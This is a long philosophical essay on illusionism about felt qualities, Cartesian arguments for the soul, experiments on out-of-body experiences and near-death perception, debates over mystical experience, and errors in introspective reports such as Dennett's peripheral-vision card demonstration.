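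Frankish makes a related comparison between everyday talk about how experiences feel and talk about a play. After a performance of *King Lear*, Lucy says that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. She is talking about a fictional anguish, since there was no anguish on the stage and she does not mean that the actor's gestures were heart-breaking in themselves. Frankish thinks that everyday talk about how experiences feel also describes something fictional, but that most people resemble naive theatregoers who believe the play is real. He suggests that scientists should treat people's descriptions of their experience as fictions that contain clues about the brain.

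Schwitzgebel (2006), in *No unchallengeable epistemic authority, of any sort, regarding our own conscious experience*, agrees with Dennett that people can be wrong about their experience, and for that reason he thinks Dennett should stop comparing reports of experience to fiction. People who describe their experience mean to state facts, not make up a story. Authors also can't be mistaken about their own fiction, even if they contradict themselves, as Conan Doyle could about Holmes. The comparison therefore conflicts with Dennett's own argument that people are mistaken about how much detail they see.

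Schwitzgebel prefers to compare people to witnesses in court, who have the final say over what their testimony is but no special power to make it true.

Dennett later made a different suggestion, adapted from Rorty, that people's reports of their experience may be fallible but incorrigible. Schwitzgebel replies with a story about the only person ever to visit a certain island, who comes home and describes the inside of a flower that grows there. Botanists know that very similar flowers on nearby islands all differ from her description in one key feature. They have good theoretical reasons to expect this flower to differ in the same way, and they know how an amateur could have misperceived it. It may be reasonable for them to correct her, although none of them has been to the island. Scientists could in principle build a similar case against someone's report of her own experience.

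Frankish's analogy with naive theatregoers does not fully answer Schwitzgebel. A man who thinks Lear is real and says that Lear is suffering has said something false, not created a fiction. If people who talk about felt qualities are like him, they have no more authority than he does.

Illusionists can also say that some reports are better than others without the comparison with fiction. Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, uses the label "red*" for the brain state that red objects normally cause in a person. If she is in that state, he counts her report of a "subjectively red feel" as accurate, even if the object in front of her is orange, and a report of a green feel as inaccurate. On this account, she can be wrong about her own mind even though neither feel exists.

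### Why the mistake seems impossible

Kammerer says that most people who hear about illusionism find it crazy, and even absurd. He calls the task of explaining this reaction the illusion meta-problem and argues that earlier illusionists neglected it. Pereboom's hypothesis, for example, could explain why people believe in felt qualities, but not why they find it so hard to make sense of the idea that they might be wrong.

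Strong confidence doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Kammerer is extremely confident that he has two hands, but he can easily imagine hallucinating them. He finds it much harder to imagine that he seems to be having an experience of red when he isn't having one. This is different from imagining someone who misjudges her experience. Most people can understand the story of the blindfolded freshman who feels an icicle and thinks he is in pain, but they can't imagine that everything seemed to him exactly as if he were in pain when he wasn't.

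Kammerer's explanation is that people are born with an unconscious theory of mind, which they use to understand both themselves and others. It includes roughly these principles:

- Things can appear to a person either accurately or inaccurately.
- They appear to her because something affects her inwardly, and this inner state is an experience.
- What appears to her is whatever her inner state resembles. More exactly, a red rose appears to her if, of all the states she could be in, she is in one that resembles the presence of a red rose as closely as any.
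- An experience of a red rose is an inner state that makes a red rose appear to her.

These principles make it easy to understand ordinary illusions. Julie could be in the state that most resembles the presence of a red rose when there is no rose in front of her.

Now suppose it appears to Julie that she is having an *experience* of a red rose. According to the principles, she must be in the state that most resembles an experience of a red rose. But nothing resembles that experience more closely than the experience itself, so Julie must really be having it. Anyone who thinks about experience using these principles will find it contradictory that she only seems to be having it.

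Conversely, if Julie is having the experience, she is in the state that most resembles it, so it must appear to her that she is having it. Kammerer's theory therefore predicts that people will find it natural to think of experiences as self-intimating and of introspection as infallible.

Kammerer thinks these principles are false, because no inner state makes something appear to a person by resembling it. Illusionists can avoid the contradiction by using "appear" in a different sense. In this sense, something appears to be the case if a person is momentarily disposed to believe it, and nothing else she believes can remove that disposition. Experiences could then appear to exist without existing, which makes illusionism coherent, though not intuitive.

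Kammerer aims only to show how the intuition could arise if illusionism is true, and says he has not given evidence that people's minds work this way. But he does point out that philosophers have often thought that experiences resemble their objects, and that other instinctive theories contain serious mistakes. For example, people tend to think a vacuum cleaner works by a basic force of sucking.

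Kammerer also notes that his account of how people think about experience is neutral about whether experiences exist. A realist could accept all of it except the claim that nothing fits people's concept of an experience. The account therefore threatens infallibility more than realism. If people would find introspective error inconceivable whether or not it ever happened, their finding it inconceivable is poor evidence that it can't happen.

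### Shabasson's three hypotheses

Shabasson explains the illusion differently. In his view, people infer that felt qualities exist, without noticing that they are inferring anything. His explanation relies on three hypotheses:

1. **Introspective opacity.** When a woman sees a ripe tomato, a process in her brain classifies the resulting state as red*. She is aware of the result, but not of how her brain reached it.
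2. **The infallibility intuition.** Her judgement that she is having a red feel strikes her as impossible to get wrong. If she doubts that the tomato is red, she can look again. But if it then looks orange, she won't conclude that it never looked red to her. Shabasson speculates that judgements seem infallible to people when they have no way to check them and no habit of trying.
3. **The justification constraint.** Anyone who judges that something is so must believe, at least tacitly, that she has a reason to. It would be absurd to say, "It is raining, but I have no reason to believe that it is."

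Suppose the woman judges that she is having a red feel. She takes the judgement to be infallible, so she assumes that something must justify it. She isn't aware of the physical properties of her brain state, so she infers that some other property, felt redness, makes her right. A judgement that she is having a green feel would need a different justification, so she thinks of felt greenness as a different property. Because she doesn't notice the inference, she thinks she is directly aware of both properties.

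Shabasson does not think the brain contains any inner picture of felt redness. When people contemplate the way red looks to them, he says, they are "contemplating nothing whatsoever". He uses this to explain why nobody can tell a person blind from birth what red is like. Unicorns and leprechauns don't exist, but people can describe how they differ because they have ideas of what each is like. In his view, people have no idea of what felt redness is like, and they mistake this lack for a quality too special to put into words.

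This also gives Shabasson an answer to the illusion meta-problem. In the film *The Matrix*, people live in a simulated world without knowing it. Most viewers think it very unlikely that they are in the same situation, but they can imagine it because, Shabasson says, nothing they believe logically rules it out. By contrast, he thinks the existence of felt qualities follows from things that people unconsciously treat as certain, so denying that there are any sounds to them like a contradiction.

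Shabasson admits that his hypotheses are speculative, and they may explain too much. The judgement "I am thinking about Paris" also seems hard to get wrong. The person making it is not aware of how her brain produced it, and she presumably believes that something justifies it. If opacity, apparent infallibility and a need for justification are enough to make people believe in felt qualities, she should be as convinced that thinking about Paris has a felt quality as she is that pain does. But many philosophers deny that thoughts have felt qualities of their own, while hardly any of them are tempted to deny that pain has them. Shabasson may need to add something specific to sensations.

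Even a complete explanation would not persuade everyone. Chalmers has objected that illusionism must be false because people obviously have phenomenal experiences. According to Closer to Truth's *Kammerer's Introspective Illusionism*, Kammerer argued in 2022 that nobody can adequately support this premise without assuming that illusionism is false. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) concedes that the intuition is powerful, but thinks it is rational for now not to trust it and to see how far illusionist research can get.

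Explaining why people find something obvious does not show that it is false. Psychologists can explain why people find it obvious that they have hands, and people do have hands. But that explanation includes the hands, whereas Kammerer's and Shabasson's explanations include no felt qualities. If either were correct, a realist could no longer defend felt qualities just by saying how obvious they are.

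## Where experience ends and interpretation begins: selves, souls and dualism

Someone can believe another person's account of an extraordinary experience and still reject what that person concludes from it. People who do this assume that the experience is distinct from the theory built on it. Belief in a soul is a good test of that assumption, because people have reached it both through careful argument and through experiences of seeming to float out of their bodies.

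### From "I exist" to a soul

In the second of his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes imagined a powerful deceiver who tricked him about the sky, the earth and his own body. Even this deceiver could not deceive him about his own existence, since there had to be someone to deceive. He concluded that "I am, I exist" is true whenever he thinks it.

He then asked what he was. He could doubt that he had a body but not that he was thinking, so he called himself a thinking thing, one that doubts, understands, wants, imagines and has sensations. At this stage he left open whether the thinking thing was distinct from his body, and he admitted that the body he was doubting might turn out to be the very thing he knew as "I".

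He answered it in the Sixth Meditation, with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. If I can clearly and distinctly understand one thing apart from another, God could make either exist without the other, so they are two different things.
2. I clearly and distinctly understand myself as something that thinks and takes up no space.
3. I clearly and distinctly understand my body as something that takes up space and does not think.
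4. So I am not my body, and I could exist without it.

A person can be certain that she is thinking without having any view about what God could separate, so this argument relies on much more than "I am, I exist".

The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that someone might clearly understand that a triangle has a right angle and yet doubt Pythagoras's theorem. It would not follow that God could make a right-angled triangle for which the theorem was false. Similarly, Descartes might understand himself as a thinking thing without realising that he was also a body. Descartes replied that he understood the mind completely enough to know that it could exist alone, whereas a property of a triangle is not a thing that could exist alone. But he could not know from the experience of thinking whether his understanding was that complete.

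### Whether there is an "I" in the experience

Other critics thought Descartes had already claimed too much before he compared his mind with his body. The physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg wrote in a notebook in the 1790s that we should say "it thinks", just as German speakers say "it lightnings" without meaning that someone is doing it. On this view, experience shows only that there is thinking, and we add the "I" because it is useful.

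Bernard Williams argued in 1978 that Lichtenberg's version leaves out a needed way to say which thoughts belong together. Suppose there is a thought that it is raining and a thought that the washing is outside. If one person has both, she may run out to fetch the washing, but if two strangers have one each, neither will. "There is thinking" does not distinguish these cases. Although Lichtenberg may have removed too much, Williams's argument does not show that there is a soul, because the thoughts might belong together by occurring in the same brain.

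In 1739, Hume reported that when he looked for the self in his own experience, he always found some particular perception, such as heat, cold, love or hatred. He concluded that a person is a bundle of such perceptions. He also conceded, with some irony, that another philosopher might find a simple, lasting self.

That concession matters because Hume's evidence is itself a report of introspection. His failure to find a self counts against its existence only if he would have noticed one. Roderick Chisholm added in 1969 that Hume described himself as coming across both the heat and the love, which seems to assume a single person who observed both. That person could exist without being among the things he observed.

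Immanuel Kant explained in 1781 why the step to a soul is so tempting. Chalmers, in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, lists him among the philosophers who tried to explain away the intuition that the self is a simple substance, meaning a thing that exists in its own right and has no parts. Kant discussed several faulty arguments about the soul, which he called paralogisms. The first goes roughly like this:

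1. Anything that can only be a subject, and never a property of something else, is a substance.
2. In all my thoughts, "I" is the subject and never a property of something else.
3. So I am a substance.

The first line is about things, whereas the second is about the role "I" plays in thoughts. "I" would play that role even if it referred to a brain process. In the same chapter, Kant imagined a row of elastic balls, each passing its motion on to the next. If substances could pass on their thoughts and memories in the same way, the last one would remember the whole series as its own past, although no single thing had lasted throughout. A person could therefore have the sense of always having been the same "I" without having a lasting soul.

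These critics showed that a person could be right that she is thinking but wrong about every further claim Descartes needed for his argument. None of them proved that there are no souls.

### A woman under the ceiling

Other people believe in a soul because they seem to have felt it leave their body. Blanke and Thut (2006), in *Inducing out-of-body experiences*, say that a person having an out-of-body experience feels located outside her body, seems to see the world from somewhere above it, and seems to see her own body from there. About one healthy person in ten has had such an experience.

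The psychologist Susan Blackmore, who has studied these experiences since having one, points out in *Out-of-body experiences, and what they tell us about our selves* (2015) that such definitions only describe how things seem. If it seems to someone that she is outside her body, she is having an out-of-body experience, whether or not anything has left her body.

In *Stimulating illusory own-body perceptions* (2002), Olaf Blanke and his colleagues described how they produced the experience with an electric current. Their patient had electrodes in her brain because doctors were investigating her epilepsy. According to Swissinfo's *Scientists trigger out-of-body experience*, she was 43 and told them, "I see myself lying in bed, from above." The electrodes were over her right angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, and her experience depended on the current and on where she was looking:

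| Current (milliamps) | What she was doing | What she experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0–2.5 | – | Sensations involving her sense of balance and movement |
| 3.5 | Looking straight ahead | Being just under the ceiling, almost touching it with her back, and looking down at her motionless body |
| 4.0–4.5 | Looking at her outstretched arms or legs | The limb getting shorter |
| 4.0–4.5 | Looking at her bent arms or legs | The limb moving |

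When she closed her eyes, she felt her upper body moving towards her legs instead. Each out-of-body experience lasted two seconds, as long as the current did. She had never had one before, and repeating the stimulation produced the same experience.

Blanke proposes that the brain normally combines sight, touch, balance and the felt position of the limbs to locate the body. If it fails to combine them, a person may feel that she is in one place while seeing her body in another.

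A dualist could reply that the current briefly loosened the patient's soul from her body. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but its other effects make it an odd explanation. Her legs seemed to get shorter when they had not, so stimulating this area seems to produce false impressions of the body, and it is simpler to treat the floating as another of them. The evidence from stimulation is thin, though, because Blanke and Thut found only two similar earlier cases, both from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. One of his patients exclaimed that he was leaving his body, but he was having a seizure at the time, and Penfield did not record whether he also seemed to see himself.

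The case also complicates the idea that only theories about experiences can be wrong. The patient's back was on the bed when she felt it near the ceiling. If experiences can misrepresent the world, hers misrepresented where she was before she had any theory about it. She could safely say only that she *seemed* to be under the ceiling.

### Moving people with cameras

Healthy people can have a similar experience without electrodes. In *The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences* (Ehrsson, 2007), seated volunteers wore a headset that showed live pictures from two cameras two metres behind them, so they saw their own backs. Ehrsson touched each volunteer's chest with a rod they couldn't see, while moving a second rod towards a spot just below the cameras, where the chest of someone sitting there would have been.

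Eighteen volunteers then rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −3 to +3. The statement that they were some distance behind the image of themselves averaged +2.1 when the two rods moved together, but only +0.5 when the rods took turns. They did not feel that they had travelled there; the statement that they had floated from their real bodies to the cameras averaged −2.1 when the rods moved together.

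With another twelve volunteers, Ehrsson swung a hammer at the empty space below the cameras. He had told them he would never hit them, but they still sweated more, as measured by electrodes on their fingers, when the rods had moved together than when the rods had taken turns. They also rated their anxiety higher, at 4.3 out of 10 compared with 2.6. In Scientific American's *Real Out-of-Body Experiences*, Ehrsson says that people can't think the illusion away. People can't think away the Müller-Lyer illusion either.

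In *Video ergo sum*, Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues (2007) shifted people's sense of where they were in the opposite direction. They showed volunteers a virtual image of their own bodies in front of them. According to Scientific American, the image appeared two metres away, and the experimenters stroked the volunteers' backs while they watched it. They then moved each of the 14 volunteers away and asked them to return to where they had been standing. On average, the volunteers stopped 24 centimetres too close to the image. People also drifted towards a mannequin when they saw one instead of their own body.

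Lenggenhager, Mouthon and Blanke (2009), in *Spatial aspects of bodily self-consciousness*, compared the two methods. Twenty-one men lay face down and watched their own bodies through a camera two metres above them. The experimenters measured where the men felt they were by asking them to imagine dropping a ball, and to press a button when they imagined letting go and again when they imagined it hitting the floor. A shorter imagined fall suggested they felt they were lower down.

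When the men saw and felt strokes on their backs at the same time, the imagined fall took 736 milliseconds, compared with 833 when the strokes did not match. This suggests that they felt themselves sinking towards the body they saw below. Strokes on the chest should have made them feel higher, but matching the strokes made no reliable difference to the time. The evidence for upward movement came mainly from the men's answers to questions about floating, which showed only a trend.

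These studies suggest that people tend to feel located where they see themselves being touched. It would be strange to attribute a 24-centimetre drift towards a mannequin to a moving soul, and the volunteers had an obvious alternative explanation because they knew about the cameras. The illusions lack some features of spontaneous out-of-body experiences, although Ehrsson said that at least one volunteer who had had one found the two alike.

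### How floating becomes a belief in the soul

In *Out-of-Body Experiences as the Origin of the Concept of a "Soul"* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes that the idea of a soul grew out of honest reports of out-of-body experiences. He notes that many cultures have believed in a kind of breath or subtle body that keeps a person alive and leaves during unconsciousness and after death. He thinks it was highly rational for early humans, who knew nothing about the brain, to conclude from these experiences that people could exist without their bodies.

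According to Metzinger, anyone who has had an out-of-body experience will find it "almost impossible not to become an ontological dualist". He cites a survey in which 73% of respondents said that the experience had changed their attitude to life after death, and another in which 66% said they had come to believe in it. These figures suggest that the experience is very persuasive, but they depend on people's own accounts of why their beliefs changed. A person can also believe in life after death without being a dualist. For example, she may expect God to resurrect her body.

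The same experience can also leave people with different beliefs. In *Seeing Myself*, Blackmore (2017) describes having an out-of-body experience as a student in 1970 and concluding that she had a soul or astral body, which she now thinks was wrong. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Explaining out-of-body experiences*, she recalls that a friend told her she had been "astral projecting", the only explanation they had. A profile in The New Yorker reports that Metzinger, by contrast, was already convinced that the brain produces the mind when he had an out-of-body experience, which made it doubly shocking.

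Metzinger's historical claim is harder to assess. His evidence shows that the experience could have inspired a belief in souls, but not that it did. The anthropologist Edward Tylor suggested in 1871 that the idea came partly from dreams, in which people seem to travel and to meet the dead. Several of the words Metzinger lists, including the Greek *pneuma*, also mean "breath", so the idea may instead have come from noticing that the dead stop breathing.

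Out-of-body experiences also fit Descartes's idea of the soul rather badly. Descartes thought that the mind takes up no space, but people who seem to leave their bodies usually feel that they are somewhere. Metzinger quotes a Swiss biochemist, Ernst Waelti, who felt himself roll out of bed in a body made of something between gas and liquid, and was surprised that his head did not hit the bedside table. Metzinger accepts that people first thought of the soul as a ghostly double, and that philosophers made the idea more abstract over many centuries. If he is right, out-of-body experiences were only the starting point for the idea.

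The Brains Blog's *What do out of body experiences tell us about self-consciousness* (2013) warns against concluding that there is a "real" self that the body merely houses. Some details suggest that the brain invents part of the scene. For example, one patient always saw his body with combed hair, even when he knew his hair was uncombed. Metzinger nevertheless says it remains logically possible that souls exist. Explaining why people believe in souls would not show that there are none, although we might no longer need souls to explain the experience.

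### Pictures that only a floating patient could see

If something that can see leaves the body, it might see things that the body can't. *AWARE-AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues, 2014) tested this with people whose hearts had stopped. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies*, an article from a society for psychical research, fifteen hospitals each put up 50 to 100 high shelves. Each shelf held a picture that faced the ceiling.

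The study recorded 2,060 cardiac arrests and interviewed 140 survivors. Two of them described seeing and hearing their own resuscitation. One, a 57-year-old man, said he had looked down from a corner of the room at a heavily built, bald man in blue scrubs. The hospital's records fitted his account. But both patients had been in rooms without a shelf, where 78% of the cardiac arrests happened, so neither could have seen a hidden picture.

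Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues (2023) followed this with *AWAreness during REsuscitation*, a study at 25 sites that used a computer and headphones to present pictures and sounds during resuscitation. Of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 gave interviews. Nobody identified the picture. One person identified the sound, but hearing it through headphones would not require leaving the body. Six of the 28 had what the researchers call a transcendent experience of death, so even if such patients can see from the ceiling, very few had a chance to show it.

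*Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ross, Jan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of test during operations in which surgeons cool the patient and stop the circulation. None of the 35 patients interviewed remembered the picture or the words "apple, pear, banana" that the researchers had presented. Three named the right fruits when asked for the first three that came to mind. The researchers call this a possible sign of learning, but these are common fruits, and some people would have picked them anyway.

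Earlier researchers had tested people who said they could leave their bodies at will or in their sleep. Weiler, Pehlivanova and Cozzolino (2026), in *From laboratory targets to experiential authenticity*, describe the best-known success. A young woman called Miss Z, on her fourth night in the psychologist Charles Tart's laboratory, correctly reported a five-digit number he had placed on a high shelf. Another of Tart's participants, Robert Monroe, failed a similar test, and nobody identified the target in four further experiments.

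Weiler and colleagues think such tests don't suit the experience, because people who feel they have left their bodies are often drawn to things that matter to them and may not care about a number on a shelf. This might be true, but it also makes failures easy to explain. If failed tests don't count against accurate perception outside the body, the evidence for it has to come mostly from successful tests, which have been rare.

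Even if patients correctly identified the picture on the shelf, this would not establish that people have immortal souls. In *Are Out-of-Body Experiences Evidence for Survival?* (1983), Blackmore argued that something would have to both leave the body and be able to survive the body's death. If every patient failed the test, they might still have had the experiences they described, because the test checks only whether they were really looking down from the ceiling.

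The survivors in the 2014 study gave their first interviews between three days and a year after their hearts had stopped. A patient might vividly remember floating during her cardiac arrest when she actually had the experience while waking up. She would then be wrong about when the experience happened, even if she remembered correctly what it was like.

### Whether people are natural dualists

If people everywhere tend to think of minds as separable from bodies, they might interpret an out-of-body experience as the soul leaving the body without having learned this from their culture. In *Descartes' Baby* (2004), the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that people are natural dualists. In a study Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund published the same year, children watched a puppet show in which an alligator eats a mouse. The children tended to say that the dead mouse no longer needed food or water,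 but they were more willing to say that it still had wants and beliefs.

Maciej Chudek and his colleagues looked for similar intuitions in Canada and Fiji. They showed people scenes that could be interpreted as a mind moving from one body to another, and people in both places tended to interpret them that way. This counts against the suggestion that only people brought up on Western philosophy or religion think like dualists.

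However, H. Clark Barrett and his colleagues concluded in 2021 that people can easily think like dualists but don't do so by default. Their study, the largest cross-cultural study of beliefs about death, covered six populations, including several non-Western societies. Like Bering and Bjorklund, they found that people thought knowledge and desires were more likely to continue after death than bodily functions. But in every population, most people said in most of their answers that neither would continue.

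The two findings are compatible because one compares beliefs about the mind with beliefs about the body. Someone who says a dead man definitely can't be hungry and probably can't miss his wife treats his mind and body differently, but she does not think his mind has survived.

Chalmers points out that this research is also limited because most of it is about the self, not experience. A person may think that nobody could ever leave their body and still find it hard to believe that the feeling of a burn is physical. Few researchers have asked ordinary people whether such feelings are physical, so nobody knows how common this doubt is. Richert and Harris also found in 2008 that many undergraduates they questioned thought of the soul as different from the mind, so an answer about one may be weak evidence about the other.

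### Dualism without leaving the body

Most contemporary philosophers who defend dualism rely on arguments, so it would be unfair to say that all dualists have over-interpreted an experience. The best-known argument is that zombies are conceivable and therefore possible, so physicalism is false.

Nothing in this argument is about floating, and its conclusion is not about a soul. Someone who accepts it could believe that brains have non-physical properties and that people cease to exist when they die.

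The argument relies partly on experience, because a person judges whether zombies are conceivable by considering what her own experience is like. But the step from "conceivable" to "possible" relies on a general principle. In a survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 36% said zombies are conceivable but not possible. Overall, 56% favoured physicalism about the mind and 27% rejected it.

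Descartes argued similarly that he could exist without his body because he could clearly understand himself apart from it. Metzinger thinks that people who have had out-of-body experiences reason in much the same way, concluding that they can separate from their bodies because they so vividly seemed to do so. In all three cases, a critic can accept that the two things seem separable but deny that they are. Chalmers defends the step from "conceivable" to "possible" in detail, so the weakness of the other two arguments isn't enough to dismiss his. But his conclusion could still be false even if everything he believes about how his experience feels is true.

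(He also allows that dualism may start with an intuition that people have before they hear any arguments. Critics use this to suggest that the arguments are only as trustworthy as whatever produces the intuition.)

### Mystics and the waxwork policeman

So far it has been fairly easy to say which claims go beyond the experience. The philosopher Walter Stace thought we could also separate experience from interpretation in mystical experiences, in which people feel that all distinctions have disappeared. In *Mysticism and Philosophy* (1960), he discussed a story about a visitor to Madame Tussauds who tried to speak to a policeman at the entrance and then realised the policeman was made of wax. Stace thought the visitor had a visual experience and interpreted it first as a living policeman and then as a waxwork.

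Stace argued that mystics in different traditions have essentially the same experience of unity but interpret it differently. A Christian calls it union with God, a Hindu may call it discovering that the self is identical with Brahman, the ultimate reality, and a Buddhist may mention neither God nor a self. These interpretations conflict, so at least some must be false, even if the experience is the same in every case.

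He did not think anyone could describe an experience without interpreting it at all. Even calling it "an undifferentiated unity" classifies it. But he thought this description added far less interpretation than "union with the creator of the universe", so interpretation could be a matter of degree.

Steven Katz rejected this picture in an influential 1978 essay, declaring that "There are NO pure (i.e. unmediated) experiences." He argued that a mystic's upbringing, training and expectations shape the experience itself, not just the later report. On his view, a Hindu mystic has a Hindu experience, rather than a neutral experience later described in Hindu terms. Katz supported this by pointing out that Jewish mystics typically describe clinging closely to God while remaining distinct from him, rather than dissolving into him.

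The reports do differ, but Stace can explain that too. If mystics interpret the same experience using different doctrines, their reports should also differ. To decide between the two explanations, we would have to compare the experiences without relying on the reports, and nobody knows how to do that.

Robert Forman replied to Katz in 1990 that some meditators report being conscious without any thoughts, perceptions or feelings. He argued that such an experience has no content for their concepts to shape. But the meditators have to describe the episode afterwards, and the woman who told her teacher that she had not had a thought for a week shows how unreliable such reports can be.

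Katz's view is plausible for many ordinary experiences. Someone who learns Russian begins to hear words where she used to hear a stream of noise. Her experience itself seems to have changed, not just her opinion of it. If so, we cannot hope to find any part of experience that learning has not affected.

Her experience and her beliefs are still different things. Her knowledge of Russian helps to explain why a sentence sounds the way it does to her, but the speaker could still be lying. Similarly, a lifetime of prayer might affect how a mystic's experience feels without making it a reliable guide to whether God exists. Katz gives good reasons to doubt that we can describe an experience exactly as it would have been without any concepts. But we can still see that someone who says "God exists" or "I have a soul" is claiming more than how an experience felt.

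The line between experience and interpretation will sometimes be blurred. Suppose a man feels that he is near the ceiling and that he is a spirit. If a friend later persuades him that spirits don't exist, his memory of the experience may start to feel different. He might then be unable to say whether being a spirit was part of the experience or something he believed about it.

### Whether "it has a felt quality" is an interpretation too

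Strong illusionists think realists draw the line between experience and interpretation where it suits their view. If a person goes beyond her experience when she says its redness is non-physical, she may already go beyond it when she says it has a felt quality of redness.

Disagreements about where the redness is make this worry more serious. Frankish notes that, according to some philosophers, a person who attends to her experience of a tomato finds only the features that the tomato seems to have. The redness seems to be on its skin, just as a pain seems to be in a toe. On this view, "my experience has a red quality" is already theory, because it moves the redness from the tomato to the mind. Frankish describes a version of illusionism in which vision represents the tomato itself as having a felt redness that nothing really has.

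A realist can give up her claim about where felt redness is located and say only that it exists, whether it belongs to the tomato, to her experience or to some relation between them. She still disagrees with the illusionist, but she has had to make her claim vaguer to defend it.

The realist's main answer is that these theories are about the felt quality of experience. Blackmore could give up her belief in an astral body without changing her mind about how floating had felt. Likewise, a dualist who becomes a physicalist can agree with his earlier self about how a burn feels. But without the feeling of the burn, the realist argues, there would be no experience left to interpret.

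Illusionists can apply the same test and get a different result. Someone who becomes an illusionist is still inclined to judge that her burns have a felt quality. She has stopped believing in felt qualities but her experience has continued as before, so the belief in felt qualities looks like an interpretation too. The realist will answer that the feeling has stayed the same, while the illusionist will say that only a brain state and the judgements it tends to produce have. The test can't settle the dispute, because they disagree about what has stayed the same.

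The realist can also compare the illusionist with Lichtenberg. When Lichtenberg removed the "I" from "I think", he was left with "there is thinking", which seems at least as certain as what he started with. When an illusionist removes the feeling from a burn, he is left with a brain state that represents damage and makes the person pull her hand away. That description is no more obvious to her than the fact that it hurts. So the illusionist seems to be replacing what she was aware of with a theory about it, rather than stripping an interpretation away from something more basic.

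This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it does not refute illusionism. Illusionists think their description is part of the best explanation of why people believe in felt qualities, and a good explanation can be less obvious than the belief it explains.

The realist might try to make her claim too modest to be called a theory. She could say only that, by attending, she can notice some difference between seeing red and seeing green. But an illusionist can agree, because the two brain states are different and introspection can detect the difference. To disagree with him, she has to add that the two experiences *feel* different, and he will say that this addition is an interpretation.

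She can reply that she is not adding anything, because when she burns her hand she does not first notice a difference in her mind and then conclude that it hurts. Illusionists can accept that she draws no conscious conclusion, since they think introspection presents the burn to her as a feeling from the start. The patient who felt she was under the ceiling did not consciously work out where she was either, and she was wrong. But the patient could be wrong because her body was on the bed, whatever she felt. The burn is a similar case only if her hand could seem to hurt when it did not hurt at all.

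## What errors in reports of experience show

Many of the mistakes philosophers discuss are invented, but psychologists have recorded plenty of real ones. It is often hard to say what went wrong in them. Suppose a woman sees a black card and says that it looked red. At least four things could have failed:

- **Her experience.** The black card really did look red to her.
- **Her belief about the experience.** The card looked no particular colour, but she believed that it looked red.
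- **Her memory.** The card looked black, and a moment later she remembered it as having looked red.
- **Her words.** The card looked black and she knew it, but she said "red" by mistake, or because she thought the experimenter wanted to hear it.

Only a false belief about a present experience counts against the view that such beliefs cannot be false. People who hold this view can accept that the other three failures are common.

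### Dennett's card demonstration

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett described a demonstration with a pack of cards. You fix your eyes on a point straight ahead, hold a card at arm's length just outside your field of view, and slowly move it inwards. You notice the card moving before you can tell whether it is red or black, and you can't say which card it is until it is almost directly in front of you.

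Eyes pick out fine shapes and colours only within one or two degrees of the point they are aimed at, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. This surprises most people. But Schwitzgebel, in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, points out that the surprise shows only that people overestimate what they can detect. They might still be right about their experience, because the brain could use memory and expectation to fill in the edges of a scene.

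Schwitzgebel therefore asks people about the experience itself. When they look at a desk and consider how much of it looks clear at one moment, most say that a fairly large area does. He then asks them to let their eyes wander over a book's cover while they attend to how the parts they aren't looking at appear. Most conclude that only a tiny, constantly moving area is ever clear, and admit they were wrong before. He thinks they went wrong because whenever they wondered whether an object on the desk, such as a stapler, looked clear, they looked directly at it, which made it look clear.

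Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't depend on people's second answer being right. If it is wrong, careful people who took their time have still made a large mistake about their experience. One could object that both answers were true, because the experience itself changed when people began to study it in a new way. But then people who say their first answer was mistaken are wrong about that, and have failed to notice a huge change in how things look to them.

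### Three options for a realist

jacktlab tried Dennett's demonstration in front of a mirror, so that he could check that his eyes weren't moving. The first card looked black and was red. The next looked red and was black. He counts these as ordinary errors about the cards. After a few more attempts, though, the cards began to look neither red nor black. Yet whenever he wasn't trying to identify a card, his vision seemed to be in full colour all the way to the edges.

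He thinks a realist about felt qualities has three ways to describe this, and that none of them leaves introspection reliable:

| What the realist could say | Why jacktlab thinks it undermines introspection |
|---|---|
| The edges of his visual experience are not fully coloured, although they seem to be when he introspects. | He is wrong about his own experience. |
| The edges are fully coloured, but he can't report the colours accurately. | He is unaware of what he is experiencing. |
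| The edges are fully coloured until he tries to identify a colour, and then they become indeterminate. | He has no good grounds for believing that this happens, and it explains his experience no better than the other options. |

He also can't tell by introspection which description is correct. If felt qualities are more than states that incline a person to believe she is having a certain experience, he asks, what stops her beliefs about them from being wildly wrong?

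One commenter replied that jacktlab was wrong about how detailed his experience was, not about whether he was having it. He had wrongly expected vision to be as detailed at the edges as in the centre. When he finally attended to a card, he said it looked indeterminate, which was probably accurate, so introspection corrected his mistake. Another commenter added that realists don't think having an experience tells a person which concept to apply to it.

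This is a good defence of what jacktlab said about the cards. On this reply, though, he was still wrong to think the edges of his vision looked fully coloured. That was a belief about his experience, held while he was having it, and calling it a theory doesn't change what it was about. The reply does help Chalmers, who never claimed that sweeping judgements about a whole visual field are infallible.

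Tim Bayne defends introspection differently in *Introspective Insecurity*. He distinguishes direct judgements, which people make in a single act of attention, from indirect ones, which they form by keeping track of many such acts. "A wide area looks sharp to me" is an indirect judgement, while "This card doesn't look sharp" is a direct one, and it fits how badly people do when they try to name the card. Bayne accepts Schwitzgebel's diagnosis of the mistake, but argues that we reject the indirect judgement because we trust the direct one. The demonstration therefore can't be a reason to distrust introspection in general.

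Bayne's distinction fits the people who looked at the stapler and then at the pen. It fits jacktlab less clearly, who says his visual field seems fully coloured while he introspects. Bayne could answer that nobody can attend to a whole visual field at once, so any judgement about all of it must be indirect.

### Two stranger cases

jacktlab also imagines a patient whose eyes respond only to brightness but who insists that he sees in colour. He says correctly that grass is green and bananas are yellow. When he looks at unfamiliar objects, he only guesses, and he may give the same piece of cloth a different colour each time he sees it. He is sincere, and the mismatch baffles him. A realist could say that he has grey experiences and thinks they are coloured, or that he has colour experiences that vary at random. He might also have experiences of some other quality, such as a kind of texture,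 and think that this is what everyone else means by "colour". Again, the patient has no way to tell which.

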